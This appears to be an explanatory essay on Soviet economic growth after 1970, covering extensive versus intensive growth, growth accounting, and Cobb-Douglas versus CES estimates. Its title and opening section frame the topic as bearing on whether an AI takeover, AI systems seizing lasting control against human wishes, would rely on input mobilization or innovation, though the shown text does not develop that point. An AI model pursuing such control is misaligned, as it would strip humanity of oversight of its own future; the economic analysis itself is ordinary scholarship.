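# Extensive and intensive growth: the Soviet slowdown after 1970 and the question it raises about AI takeover

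## What extensive and intensive growth mean, and how Soviet growth slowed

An economy can raise its output in two ways. Extensive growth comes from using more labor, land or capital (the buildings, machines and other equipment used in production). Intensive growth comes from getting more output from each unit of input, for instance through a better machine design or a better-run factory. Most economies do both at once, but the Soviet Union, the communist state that covered Russia and fourteen other present-day countries until 1991, relied unusually heavily on extensive growth. Its economy grew fast for about four decades after 1928, then slowed until output per head barely rose in the 1980s. Economists still disagree about the cause. The Soviet record also bears on whether an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, would depend on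 mobilizing inputs or on sustained innovation.

### Workers, machines and diminishing returns

In a workshop, ten tailors with ten sewing machines make 100 shirts a day. If the owner hires ten more tailors and buys ten more machines, the workshop makes about 200. Output per tailor has not changed, and the owner can repeat the step as long as there are tailors to hire.

Now suppose the town has run out of tailors. The owner can still buy machines, which raises the amount of capital per worker. Economists call this capital deepening. A second machine for each tailor helps, because it can be kept threaded in a different color, but it helps less than the first did. Under a formula that economists commonly use, with a weight of 0.4 on capital, ten extra machines raise output from 100 shirts to 132. The next twenty raise it to 174, or 21 more shirts for every ten machines. The forty after that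 raise it to 230, or 14 more for every ten. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns to capital, meaning that each further machine adds less output when the number of workers does not rise with it. Intensive growth would come from a cutting pattern that wastes less cloth, or a machine that costs the same and sews faster. It needs no extra tailors, and its gains do not shrink merely because the workshop already has many machines.

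Capital deepening raises output per worker, so it is easy to mistake for intensive growth, and Soviet leaders counted it as such. According to Harrison's *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (2002), the leadership of the mid-1960s used "extensive" growth to mean new factories and building sites that drew millions of workers out of the countryside. They used "intensive" growth to mean better use of existing resources, including heavier investment per worker in existing plants. Western economists usually treat all growth from added inputs, including capital deepening, as extensive.

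In *Soviet Economic Growth*, a survey of Western research, Ofer classifies growth as extensive when the capital stock grows faster than output and intensive when it grows more slowly. Suppose an economy owns capital worth two years of its output. If it invests 16 percent of output, its capital stock grows by 8 percent a year, ignoring wear and tear. Once capital reaches three years of output, the same 8 percent growth takes 24 percent of output. An economy that grows extensively therefore has to invest an ever larger share of its output to keep its capital growing at the same rate, and the increase comes out of consumption or defense.

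### How central planning worked

The Soviet state owned most of the means of production. The Communist Party leadership set priorities, and planners rather than markets decided what to make. From 1928, five-year plans laid out the main lines of development, and annual plans turned them into orders. Gosplan, the state planning committee, drew up the plans, and ministries, each in charge of a branch of industry such as steel or chemicals, divided the targets among their enterprises. There were too many industrial products for Moscow to control individually, so planners set most targets as a total value of output and fixed physical quantities only for a handful of basic goods. Because one enterprise's output was another's input, the plan also had to allocate materials. A tractor plant got its steel through the plan and could not outbid other buyers for it. The state also set prices, mostly as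 average cost plus a markup, so a high price did not reliably indicate scarcity.

Planners deliberately set ambitious targets, and managers earned their bonuses chiefly by meeting the year's output target. This one-year horizon suited routine production but discouraged anything that interrupted it, such as a major repair or a new product. The targets left no slack, so shortages were constant, and when supplies fell short planners protected high-priority sectors, above all heavy industry and defense, at the expense of the rest. Managers responded by hoarding materials and workers, making their own spare parts, and employing a *tolkach*, an unofficial fixer who chased late deliveries. The state took enterprises' profits and covered their losses. Ofer judges that such a system works best just after leaders have set a course, when it can direct labor and investment to a few clear goals, and much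 less well when the course has to change.

### The growth record

Soviet gross national product (GNP), the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year, grew by an average of 4.2 percent a year between 1928 and 1985, including the war years, according to Ofer's figures. At that rate, the economy grew about tenfold over the period. In *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, Allen (2001) compared income per head across countries from 1928 to 1970 and judged the Soviet Union arguably the world's second most successful economy over those years, after Japan.

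Soviet GNP growth slowed from 5.7 percent a year in the 1950s to 5.2 percent in the 1960s, 3.7 percent in 1970–75, 2.6 percent in 1975–80 and 2.0 percent in 1980–85. Output per head grew more slowly than GNP because the population was also growing. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), in *New Russian Economic History*, put the growth of output per head at 3.4 percent a year in the 1950s and 0.7 percent in the 1980s.

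Soviet leaders compared their economy with that of the United States. Ofer reports that total Soviet output was about a quarter of the American level in 1928, 40 percent in 1955, half in 1965 and 60 percent in 1977. Output per head was further behind. In the estimates that Harrison uses, it rose from 20 percent of the American level in 1929 to 36 percent in 1973, stayed near there for a decade, and was down to 32 percent by 1989. Other estimates of the level are much higher or lower because economists disagree about how to value Soviet goods, but it is fairly clear that the catching up stopped in the 1970s. Soviet output per head fell more relative to Western Europe's, from about half in both 1964 and 1973 to 41 percent in 1989.

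### Growth accounting

To find out how much of this growth was extensive, economists use growth accounting, which splits output growth into the parts due to capital, labor and total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of combined inputs. The usual starting point is the Cobb-Douglas production function, the formula behind the shirt example:

*Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)*

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labor, and *A* is the level of TFP. The exponent *α*, called capital's share, gives the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent and labor stays the same. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both capital and labor doubles output. Dividing both sides by the number of workers leaves output per worker equal to *A* times capital per worker raised to the power *α*. In terms of yearly growth rates, to a close approximation, that becomes:

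*growth of output per worker = α × growth of capital per worker + TFP growth*

To calculate TFP growth, an economist measures the growth of output per worker and capital per worker, chooses a value for *α*, and subtracts capital's contribution from output growth. The remainder includes the effect of new technology, but also changes in effort and in how well resources are allocated, and any errors in the other figures.

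In a market economy, the usual estimate of *α* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. *Growth in East Asia* (Sarel, 1995) gives about one-third as the common value. Soviet accounts recorded no such income, because official doctrine did not accept a return on capital as a cost of production. Western economists therefore assumed a rate of return, most often 12 percent, and calculated the share from it.

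The most widely discussed figures come from *The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995), and *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* (Popov, 2006) reproduces them. By their estimates, capital per worker grew by 7.4 percent a year in the 1950s and output per worker by 5.8 percent. With a capital share of 0.4, capital deepening contributed 0.4 × 7.4, or about 3.0 percentage points, so TFP growth was 5.8 − 3.0 = 2.8 percent. The table applies the same steps to the other periods and leaves out the war decade.

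| Period | Output per worker (% a year) | Capital per worker (% a year) | Contribution of capital deepening (points) | TFP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–39 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 1950–59 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1960–69 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 1970–79 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 1980–87 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 | −0.2 |

In the 1950s, TFP growth accounted for nearly half of the Soviet Union's growth in output per worker, so the economy was not growing only by adding inputs. Its TFP growth rate was in line with those that Easterly and Fischer found for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan over the postwar decades. Soviet growth in the 1930s came much closer to relying on inputs alone, with capital deepening supplying about four-fifths of the growth in output per worker.

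Growth of output per worker fell by 4.4 percentage points between the 1950s and the 1980s. Slower capital deepening accounts for about 1.4 of those points, and the fall in TFP growth accounts for the other 3.0. Capital per worker was still rising by 4 percent a year in the 1980s, which would be rapid in most countries, but it added very little output. Growth accounting cannot explain why, because it calculates TFP as a remainder and measures only its size.

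TFP growth declines under other values of *α* too, though the numbers change. Abram Bergson, the American economist who founded the Western study of Soviet national income, gave capital a weight of 0.33. With that weight, the same table gives TFP growth of 3.4 percent in the 1950s, 1.2 percent in the 1960s, a little under half a percent in the 1970s and 0.1 percent in 1980–87. The decline is as steep as before, but TFP growth ends just above zero instead of just below it.

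### Before and after 1970

Accounts of the Soviet slowdown often date it from 1970, which is about right for total output. The US Central Intelligence Agency, which rebuilt the Soviet accounts on Western definitions, estimated that GNP grew by nearly 5 percent a year in both halves of the 1960s and by 3.0 percent a year in 1970–75. Output per worker had begun to slow earlier. In Easterly and Fischer's figures, its growth rate almost halved between the 1950s and the 1960s, while TFP growth fell by 2.0 percentage points, then by a further 0.7 in the 1970s. Total output growth held up through the 1960s partly because employment growth rose from 1.2 to 1.7 percent a year.

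Estimates of Soviet productivity growth in the 1960s differ. Ofer's table, which Allen reprints, has it barely slowing, from 1.6 percent a year in the 1950s to 1.5 percent in the 1960s, and then stopping after 1970, with rates of 0.0 percent in 1970–75, −0.4 percent in 1975–80 and −0.5 percent in 1980–85. Easterly and Fischer's figure for the 1960s is only 0.8 percent. Part of the gap comes from the weight given to capital. Ofer's table uses Bergson's 0.33, and the same weight raises Easterly and Fischer's figure to 1.2 percent. The rest comes from differences in the underlying output, labor and capital series.

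Another possible explanation for the early part of the slowdown is that the Soviet economy had finished recovering from the Second World War. The war left it far below its earlier growth path, and an economy in that position can grow unusually fast until it catches up. *Trends in Soviet Labour Productivity, 1928–1985* (Harrison 1998) estimated yearly output per worker and tested the series for lasting breaks in the trend. Postwar recovery and its end were enough to account for both the rapid growth of the late 1940s and 1950s and the slowdown of the 1960s. Clear evidence of a break for the worse appeared only in the 1970s. If that is right, the 1950s are a misleading baseline, and the Soviet economy's underlying growth rate had been modest all along.

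The leaders who replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 saw the official growth rate falling and concluded that growth by mobilizing resources had reached its natural limits, since the countryside was running short of workers to send to the factories. They called for a switch to intensive growth and in 1965 launched reforms to make enterprises more efficient. Over the next decade, TFP growth, which the reforms were meant to raise, fell to about zero.

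That fall was new after 1970. Until then Soviet output had grown faster than inputs, though not always by much. Afterwards growth came entirely from inputs, and by the early 1980s output was growing more slowly than they were. In Ofer's table, combined inputs grew by 2.5 percent a year in 1980–85 and GNP by 2.0 percent. The capital stock was still growing by 6.3 percent a year, but employment by only 0.7 percent. A worldwide downturn that began in 1973 also slowed the United States and Western Europe, but Harrison's 2002 comparison finds the Soviet downturn much more severe. Soviet output per head grew by 3.5 percent a year from 1964 to 1973 and by 0.9 percent a year from 1973 to 1982. However, the estimate of zero TFP growth depends on the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which capital replaces labor fairly easily, and a formula that makes replacement harder gives a different result.

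Economists have offered four main explanations for the slowdown. Krugman (1994) argued that growth from expanding inputs always meets diminishing returns, and that the Soviet Union could not keep raising employment, schooling and above all capital at the rates of earlier decades. Easterly and Fischer argued that Soviet capital was a poor substitute for labor, so returns to capital fell unusually fast once capital outgrew the workforce. Most specialists on the Soviet economy, including Bergson, blamed a failure of technology, which they traced to a planning system that gave enterprises little reason to innovate. Allen blamed disastrous investment decisions made after surplus labor ran out, and the diversion of research from civilian industry to the military.

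## The view that growth came from inputs, and the inputs ran out

In the late 1950s many Western observers expected the Soviet economy to overtake the American one. Krugman, in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, recalls a 1957 article by the economist Calvin Hoover, who put Soviet growth at three times the American rate and thought the Soviet economy might be the larger one by the early 1970s. But economists who measured Soviet inputs found that increases in those inputs explained all or nearly all of the growth. The government had moved millions of workers from farms to cities, brought millions of women into paid work, lengthened hours, expanded schooling and put a growing share of industrial output into new factories.

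Krugman concluded from their work that central planning was good at mobilizing resources but poor at using them, so Western countries could not speed up their own growth painlessly by copying it. He also concluded that Soviet growth was almost certain to slow, because growth that depends on adding inputs runs into diminishing returns.

He illustrates the slowdown with an imaginary country whose workforce does not grow. Each worker has $10,000 of equipment and produces $10,000 a year, and an extra dollar of equipment adds 40 cents to yearly output. The country invests 20 percent of its output, or $2,000 per worker, which raises output by $800, or 8 percent. When equipment per worker has doubled to $20,000, output per worker is only $14,000, and an extra dollar of equipment adds perhaps 25 cents. Investing 20 percent of output, now $2,800, adds $700, or 5 percent. To keep growing at 8 percent,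 the country would have to invest about 32 percent of its output, and an even larger share later.

The example covers only capital, but the other inputs had limits too. Krugman called Singapore's growth the economic twin of Soviet growth under Stalin, and wrote that it rested largely on one-time changes in behavior, such as a near doubling of the share of the population with jobs.

### Labor and land

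Between 1928 and 1985 the Soviet population grew by 1.3 percent a year and employment by 1.9 percent, according to Ofer, so a rising share of people worked. The state abolished most legal sources of income other than work, required able-bodied men to hold jobs, and drew women into employment through wage policy, schooling and propaganda. Nearly half of all students took evening or correspondence courses, which let them study without leaving their jobs.

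By 1980, 86.6 percent of the Soviet population aged 15 to 64 was in the labor force, compared with 66.5 percent in Western Europe and 70.9 percent in the United States. Among women the rate was nearly 87 percent, compared with 48.5 percent in Western Europe and 59.7 percent in the United States. Because there was very little room left to raise participation, from then on the workforce could grow only about as fast as the population, and population growth was also slowing. By the early 1980s the workforce was growing by about 0.6 percent a year. Most of the new workers came from the Muslim peoples of the Soviet Union, who lived mainly in republics with little industry and often had less schooling, so factories elsewhere could not easily employ them.

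The early mobilization probably made the later labor shortage worse, because putting more women to work in one generation left fewer workers in the next. In a later encyclopedia article, *Economic Growth, Soviet*, Ofer argues that birth rates fell much further than they usually do as countries modernize. Soviet women worked outside the home, did much of the household work that shops and services do elsewhere, and raised children in small, crowded apartments.

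One reserve of labor remained in agriculture, which still employed more than a quarter of Soviet workers in 1980, against about 15 percent in other countries at a similar level of development. Output per worker had risen by about half between 1928 and 1950, and Harrison attributes most of that rise to workers moving off farms and to longer working hours. Industry could in principle have drawn on the remaining farm workers, but only if farms had become productive enough to maintain their output without them, and that would have been intensive growth.

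Land was also limited, but this mattered less. In the 1950s Nikita Khrushchev's government plowed up grassland in Kazakhstan and western Siberia, and the cultivated area grew by 3.3 percent a year. Bergson gave land a weight of 0.05 among the inputs, so even this campaign added less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

### Capital

With labor growing so slowly, most growth had to come from capital. The Soviet capital stock grew by 8 to 9.5 percent a year until 1975, fast enough to double every eight or nine years.

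Because capital was growing faster than output, the state had to invest an ever larger share of output. The growth rates in *Economic Growth, Soviet* imply that the capital stock grew about elevenfold between 1950 and 1980 while output grew about three and a half times. Each ruble of capital therefore supported roughly a third as much output in 1980 as in 1950. Ofer reports that investment rose from 14 to 33 percent of GNP over the same years, measured at constant prices. Capital growth still fell despite this increase, from 9.5 percent a year in the 1950s to 7.4 percent in the 1970s and 6.2 percent in the early 1980s.

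It is only partly true that Soviet investment stalled. Measured at each year's own prices, the investment share stopped rising around 1960 and stayed at 27 to 29 percent. This share measures how much the rest of the economy gave up for investment. The share at constant prices, which measures how much new capital the spending bought, was still rising twenty years later because investment goods became cheaper relative to other goods.

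The ceiling was also more political than physical. Advanced countries typically invested about 20 percent of GNP, and among those Ofer compares, only Japan and Norway invested as large a share as the Soviet Union for as long. Defense took another 13 percent of Soviet GNP in 1970 and 15 to 17 percent in the early 1980s. Consumption fell from 73 percent of GNP in 1928 to 55 percent in 1980, at least ten points below the share in most countries. Stalin let household consumption per head fall in the 1930s. His successors let it rise, partly because workers who can buy little with their wages have little reason to work hard. From 1976 the planners deliberately accepted slower capital growth.

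In Ofer's view, the leadership's haste also brought these limits on sooner. To meet the current year's targets, enterprises pumped oil so fast that water seeped into the fields and damaged later production, and farms sowed land that should have lain fallow. Planners put off investment in infrastructure, which raised later operating costs. Ofer compares this to taking out a high-interest loan that the economy had to repay in the 1970s and 1980s.

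### How much of the slowdown came from inputs

In Ofer's growth accounts, combined inputs grew by 3.2 percent a year between 1928 and 1985 and accounted for 76 percent of GNP growth. Their share was about 80 percent in the postwar period and 100 percent from 1970. In the advanced market economies the proportions were roughly the reverse. Krugman cites Robert Solow's estimate that technical progress accounted for 80 percent of the long-run rise in American income per head. The comparable Soviet figure, growth in total factor productivity as a share of growth in output per head, was 37 percent for 1928–83. Voskoboynikov (2021), in *Accounting for growth in the USSR and Russia, 1950–2012*, still reports that earlier research found Soviet growth to be input-driven.

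The shares of growth attributed to inputs and to TFP depend on the return to capital that economists assume. For the 1960s, the usual 12 percent return gives input growth of 3.7 percent a year and TFP growth of 1.5 percent, so inputs account for about 70 percent of growth. A 6 percent return gives 3.1 and 2.1 percent, which lowers the inputs' share to about 60 percent.

However, a country can get most of its growth from inputs and still slow down for another reason. The table uses Ofer's figures for GNP and TFP growth, and the growth of combined inputs is GNP growth minus TFP growth.

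| Period | GNP growth (% a year) | Growth of combined inputs (% a year) | TFP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Between the 1960s and the early 1970s, GNP growth fell by 1.5 percentage points while inputs grew as fast as before, so the whole fall came from slower growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Input growth slowed noticeably only after 1975. From the 1950s to the early 1980s, GNP growth fell by 3.7 points. Slower input growth accounts for 1.6 of these and slower TFP growth for 2.1. On these figures, the exhaustion of inputs explains a good part of the slowdown, but less than half, and little of its early stage.

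Bergson tried to find out how much of the productivity slowdown was technological. He left out most services, whose output is hard to measure, and started from a residual of 3.6 percent a year in 1950–60, 1.8 percent in 1960–70 and 0.3 percent in 1970–75. He subtracted the gains from better education and shorter hours, which had made each hour of work more productive, from workers moving off farms into more productive jobs, and from economies of scale in larger plants. He then added back the growth lost to worn-out mines, poorer farmland and the bad weather of 1970–75. He guessed that the economy's growing complexity had cancelled out any benefit from planning reforms. The remainder, his estimate of technical progress, was 2.9 percent a year in 1950–60, 1.0 percent in 1960–70 and 0.2 percent in 1970–75.

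Slower technical progress accounts for 2.7 of the 3.3 points by which Bergson's residual fell, and his adjustments for other sources of growth are small. Most of these sources eventually run out, since farm workers can leave the farm only once and years of schooling cannot rise indefinitely. His result would have fit the inputs view well if they had caused the fall in productivity growth. Ofer himself lists the failure of technology as a cause of the slowdown alongside the exhaustion of inputs.

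### The puzzle of the 1950s

Krugman's summary of the Soviet record does not fit the 1950s. Easterly and Fischer found that TFP grew 2.8 percent a year in that decade, which is hard to reconcile with growth from inputs alone, and Bergson's figure for technical progress is about the same. Popov points out that this productivity growth is also a problem for anyone who blames the later slowdown on inefficient planning, since the Soviet economy was as centrally planned in 1955 as in 1975. Resources also did not go where one would expect them to raise productivity quickly. Investment was still below 25 percent of output in 1960, and defense took 10 to 13 percent by the end of the decade.

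The size of the puzzle depends on which figures are used. *Economic Growth, Soviet* puts TFP growth in the 1950s at only 0.4 percent a year, well below the 1.7 percent of 1928–40. Its figures differ from Easterly and Fischer's mainly on output per worker, which grew by about 3.6 percent a year in the encyclopedia's table and 5.8 percent in theirs. The two sources nearly agree on capital per worker, with growth of 7.4 percent a year in one and about 7.9 percent in the other. With the lower output figure, inputs explain nearly all of the growth and the puzzle disappears. Ofer's earlier estimate of TFP growth, 1.6 percent, lies in between. Productivity probably did grow appreciably in the 1950s, but Easterly and Fischer's 2.8 percent is at the high end. TFP growth falls sharply by the 1970s in all of these series.

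Those who hold the inputs view have two replies. The first is that the 1950s were a period of recovery. Harrison found that postwar recovery and its end could account for the slowdown of the 1960s. In his model, output per worker had an underlying growth trend of 2.1 percent a year from 1929 to 1973. Purges, rearmament and war pushed the economy below that trend between 1937 and 1946. After that it closed about half of the remaining gap every nine years. By 1954 the recovery was only half complete.

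Recovery explains the timing well, but earlier tests on total GNP and GNP per head, including Harrison's own, had found no return to the prewar path. He attributes the difference partly to the price weights in the older series and partly to employment, which had risen so fast before the war that output per head could not return to its old path afterwards. His estimate of the trend also depends heavily on the figures for 1928–30, because no yearly series on output per worker exists for earlier years. Harrison studied output per worker, not TFP, and growth accounting records the rebuilding of destroyed factories as capital growth. Recovery can therefore explain fast TFP growth only to the extent that it also put existing resources back to better use, for example when arms plants settled into civilian production or broken supply links were restored.

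The other reply is that the Soviet Union could borrow technology cheaply. Ofer describes how it took machinery and know-how from the West in the 1930s, from the United States through wartime aid, and on a large scale from defeated Germany. Until the early 1960s Soviet engineers mostly bought single machines, took them apart and copied them, which required little foreign currency but a great deal of engineering work. A study of hundreds of Soviet technologies from 1917 to 1965 traced almost all of them to foreign sources. Borrowed technology raises TFP without domestic invention, and Ofer argues that it became harder to borrow cheaply over time.

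If borrowing foreign technology explains the growth of the 1950s, then the technology not yet borrowed was another reserve the Soviet Union could run down, much like its farm labor. But that reserve was far from empty in 1970. Soviet output per head was still far below the American level, so many better methods were in use abroad, and the Soviet government bought more Western equipment and whole plants in the 1960s and 1970s. Ofer reports an upper estimate that these imports added half a percentage point a year to industrial growth, or perhaps a quarter of a point to GNP growth. The economy's ability to use foreign technology seems to have declined. Krugman similarly observes that around 1960 everyone knew Soviet industry was much less efficient than American industry, and the surprise was that the gap showed no sign of closing.

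### Running out of inputs and failing to replace them

The inputs view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the Soviet Union could no longer add inputs at the old rate. The second is that productivity growth did not then replace inputs as the main source of growth, as it had in the richer market economies. Krugman's argument about diminishing returns supports only the first. It explains why a country eventually needs a new source of growth, but not why the Soviet Union failed to find one. Easterly and Fischer note that capital also grew faster than output in Japan and South Korea, so extensive growth alone does not lead to stagnation.

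The claim that inputs ran out is almost certainly true of Soviet labor, given the participation and population figures. It is only loosely true of Soviet capital, which was still growing by more than 6 percent a year in the early 1980s. In some smaller planned economies, inputs even shrank. Vonyó and Klein (2017), in *Why did socialist economies fail?*, re-estimated investment and working hours in Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland and found that combined inputs fell in Hungary and Poland after 1980. They blame the failure of growth there mainly on too little investment and labor, whereas they say the Soviet Union had plenty of resources and wasted them.

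Soviet capital also grew more slowly partly because productivity growth fell. Gomulka and Schaffer, in *A new method of long-run growth accounting*, start from the fact that technical progress raises output and so, at a given investment share, raises investment. Ordinary growth accounting credits the additional capital to inputs. With a capital share of 0.4 and a constant investment share, a one-point fall in TFP growth eventually lowers the growth of output per worker by about 1.7 points. Growth accounting would attribute one point of this to TFP and the other 0.7 to capital, although the fall in TFP growth caused both. Some of the 1.6 points of the Soviet slowdown that growth accounting attributes to slower input growth probably arose this way, so the independent effect of exhausted inputs was even smaller.

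The timing also fits the first claim poorly. Labor and investment reached their limits gradually, over two decades, but Harrison finds that the underlying growth of output per worker dropped from 2.1 to 0.5 percent a year around 1973. He doubts that the long-standing inefficiencies of planning can explain such an abrupt change, and thinks the weakening authority of planners and the declining morale of workers are more promising explanations.

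The view therefore depends more on the second claim than Krugman's version suggests. But almost all the TFP figures behind that claim come from the Cobb-Douglas formula, and the economist Martin Weitzman argued in the 1970s that this formula understates how quickly the returns to Soviet capital fell.

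## The view that capital could not replace scarce labor

The Cobb-Douglas formula holds capital's share constant, so a 1 percent rise in capital per worker always adds the same percentage to output per worker, however much capital workers already have. Soviet capital per worker rose more than sevenfold between 1950 and 1987, so the results depend heavily on this assumption. Weitzman (1970), in *Soviet postwar economic growth and capital labor substitution*, dropped it for Soviet industry. He argued that technical progress had been steady and that growth slowed because extra machines could not replace missing workers and so added less and less output. Easterly and Fischer reached the same conclusion for the whole economy in 1995.

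The argument depends on what kind of capital a country adds. A mechanical digger does the work of dozens of men with shovels, while a second shovel for each man adds almost nothing to output. Both count as capital deepening. If an economy runs short of workers and its investment mostly buys shovels, more investment will soon stop raising output, even if engineers keep improving the shovels.

### The CES production function

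The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital, firms that want to keep their costs down will raise capital per worker by σ percent. If σ is 0 they cannot adjust at all, like a taxi company that needs one driver for each car. An equivalent definition in terms of output is more useful for the Soviet case, because planners did not respond to wages in this way. When capital per worker rises by 1 percent, the extra output from one more unit of capital falls by 1/σ percent relative to the extra output from one more worker. That is 1 percent when σ is 1, as in the Cobb-Douglas formula, and 2.5 percent when σ is 0.4.

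The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function lets σ take any value:

*Y = A × [α × K^(−ρ) + (1−α) × L^(−ρ)]^(−1/ρ), where ρ = 1/σ − 1*

As before, *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labor and *A* is the level of TFP. The weight of capital relative to labor is set by *α*, which lies between 0 and 1. The exponent *ρ* (rho) equals 1/σ − 1, so it is positive when σ is below 1 and equals 1.5 when σ is 0.4. Because *K^(−ρ)* is 1/*K^ρ*, the capital term shrinks as capital grows when *ρ* is positive. As σ approaches 1, the formula turns into Cobb-Douglas with the same *α*. Doubling both capital and labor doubles output, whatever σ is.

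The tailors' workshop illustrates the difference, again with ten tailors, *α* at 0.4 and no one else to hire.

| Machines | Shirts a day, σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Shirts a day, σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 132 | 122 |
| 40 | 174 | 133 |
| 80 | 230 | 138 |
| 10,000 | 1,585 | 141 |

At σ = 0.4, the first ten extra machines add 22 shirts, and the last 9,920 add 3. Output has a ceiling. As *K* grows without limit, *K^(−ρ)* goes to zero and the capital term drops out of the formula, which leaves:

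*Y = A × (1−α)^(−1/ρ) × L*

For the workshop, the ceiling is about 141 shirts. Output has a ceiling at any σ below 1, and the ceiling is higher when σ is closer to 1. Cobb-Douglas has no ceiling, because *K^α* keeps growing as long as *K* does. Each doubling of machines raises output by 32 percent, even when there are already a thousand machines for every tailor.

Hiring more tailors or raising *A* would lift the ceiling. A country with a fixed workforce and a σ below 1 can therefore keep growing if *A* keeps rising, but as it accumulates capital, its growth rate falls toward the rate of TFP growth.

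Capital's share is no longer constant. *Production Functions Estimates for Soviet Industry and Some Implications*, a study of data for 1951–1970, includes a formula for it that in the notation used here becomes:

*capital's share = 1 / [1 + ((1−α)/α) × (K/L)^ρ]*

If σ is below 1, capital's share falls as capital per worker rises. In the workshop, it starts at 0.4 and drops to 0.19 with twenty machines and 0.08 with forty. Growth accounting with a fixed share of 0.4 would greatly overstate how much the later machines added to output. Because TFP is calculated as the remainder, TFP growth would then appear to fall when it had not.

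### Estimates for industry and for the whole economy

Weitzman fitted the CES formula to postwar Soviet industrial output. Ofer reports that Weitzman estimated σ at about 0.4 and technical progress, measured by the residual, at a constant rate of about 2 percent a year. Weitzman concluded that by the late 1960s capital had "outstripped labor growth by a wide enough margin" for diminishing returns to hold back output growth significantly. He also claimed that the CES formula fitted the data better than Cobb-Douglas.

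This directly challenged Bergson, who used fixed shares and found falling productivity growth. Several economists repeated the exercise over the next decade. Ofer cites one estimate that productivity growth did not decline and another that it rose, though neither used data from the early 1980s, when growth was slowest.

Later estimates don't all agree. In *Capital-Labour Substitution and Slowdown in Soviet Economic Growth* (1990), Bairam let the elasticity vary over time and found it below 1 and falling quite rapidly. But in *Elasticity of Substitution, Technical Progress and Returns to Scale* (1991), he estimated five major branches of industry separately and found that Cobb-Douglas, which has an elasticity of 1, was the right formula for all of them except food processing. A low elasticity for the whole economy may therefore partly reflect how planners spread capital and labor across branches,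 as well as how easily machines could replace workers within each branch.

When Easterly and Fischer compared countries, Soviet growth looked very poor for the amount the country invested. Japan and South Korea had also invested heavily without the same result, so Easterly and Fischer tested whether Soviet returns to capital had fallen unusually fast. The annual series they used are in the World Bank's *The Soviet Economic Decline Dataset* and cover the whole country from 1928 to 1987. For the CES estimates they used the years from 1950 and nonlinear least squares, which searches for the values of σ, *α* and TFP growth that bring the formula closest to actual output. They allowed TFP growth to differ between decades, so the estimates could have shown a decline in it. Three of their four data sets gave a low elasticity.

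Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth*, lists their results for the CIA's output series. The estimate of σ was 0.37, and TFP grew by 1.09 percent a year in the 1950s, 1.10 in the 1960s, 1.16 in the 1970s and 1.09 in 1980–87. On these figures, the Soviet slowdown did not come from a decline in technical progress. However, Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in the estimation that changes the results substantially.

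Their estimate of *α* was 0.96, which would be absurdly high for capital's share, but *α* equals that share only when *K* and *L* are the same number, and that depends on the units. Counting workers in thousands instead of millions changes *α* but not σ. When Saul re-estimated the formula with capital and labor both set to 1 at the start of the period, σ was still 0.37 and *α* was 0.77. Capital's estimated share in 1950 was therefore 0.77, which is still very high.

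With σ at 0.37 and *α* at 0.77, and with TFP held at its 1950 level, no amount of capital could have raised Soviet output per worker above roughly 2.4 times what it was in 1950. By 1987 the sevenfold rise in capital per worker had already raised it to about 2.2 times its 1950 value. If the estimates are right, adding more capital could raise output per worker very little further, so it could grow only about as fast as TFP, at 1.1 percent a year. Its actual growth in 1980–87 was 1.4 percent.

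### What happened to capital's share

A simpler calculation gives the same result without estimating *α*. Popov reproduces Easterly and Fischer's TFP growth rates at an elasticity of 0.4, alongside the growth of output and capital per worker. Subtracting TFP growth from the growth of output per worker gives the part due to capital deepening, and dividing that by the growth of capital per worker gives capital's share. For the 1950s, the share is (5.8 − 1.1) ÷ 7.4 = 0.64.

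| Period | Output per worker (% a year) | TFP growth at σ = 0.4 (% a year) | Due to capital deepening (points) | Capital per worker (% a year) | Implied capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–59 | 5.8 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 0.64 |
| 1960–69 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 0.35 |
| 1970–79 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.18 |
| 1980–87 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 0.08 |

The last figure is the least precise because it rests on a difference of 0.3 points between two rounded numbers, so the true share could easily be 0.05 or 0.10. The overall fall is much too large for rounding to explain, and it is roughly what the CES formula predicts. Capital per worker rose by about 90 percent between the mid-1950s and the mid-1960s. With σ at 0.4, that should have cut a share of 0.64 to about 0.40, and the calculated share is 0.35.

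In this calculation, capital accounts for the whole 4.4-point fall in the growth of output per worker. About 1.2 points come from slower growth of capital per worker, and the other 3.2 come from a fall in how much each percentage point of capital growth added to output growth. When capital's share was fixed at 0.4, falling TFP growth accounted for 3.0 points of the slowdown in the same data.

This account also removes much of the puzzle of the 1950s. Under it, productivity grew by an unremarkable 1.1 percent a year in that decade, instead of 2.8. Output grew fast because capital was scarce and new factories were very productive.

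The formula only partly fits the timing of the slowdown. It produces a gradual slowdown, with the largest falls early on, when the share is high and has the furthest to drop. Easterly and Fischer's series has that pattern. But Harrison found an abrupt drop around 1973, which a smooth curve of diminishing returns does not produce, so on that evidence something else must have happened in the 1970s.

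### Returns on capital that are hard to believe

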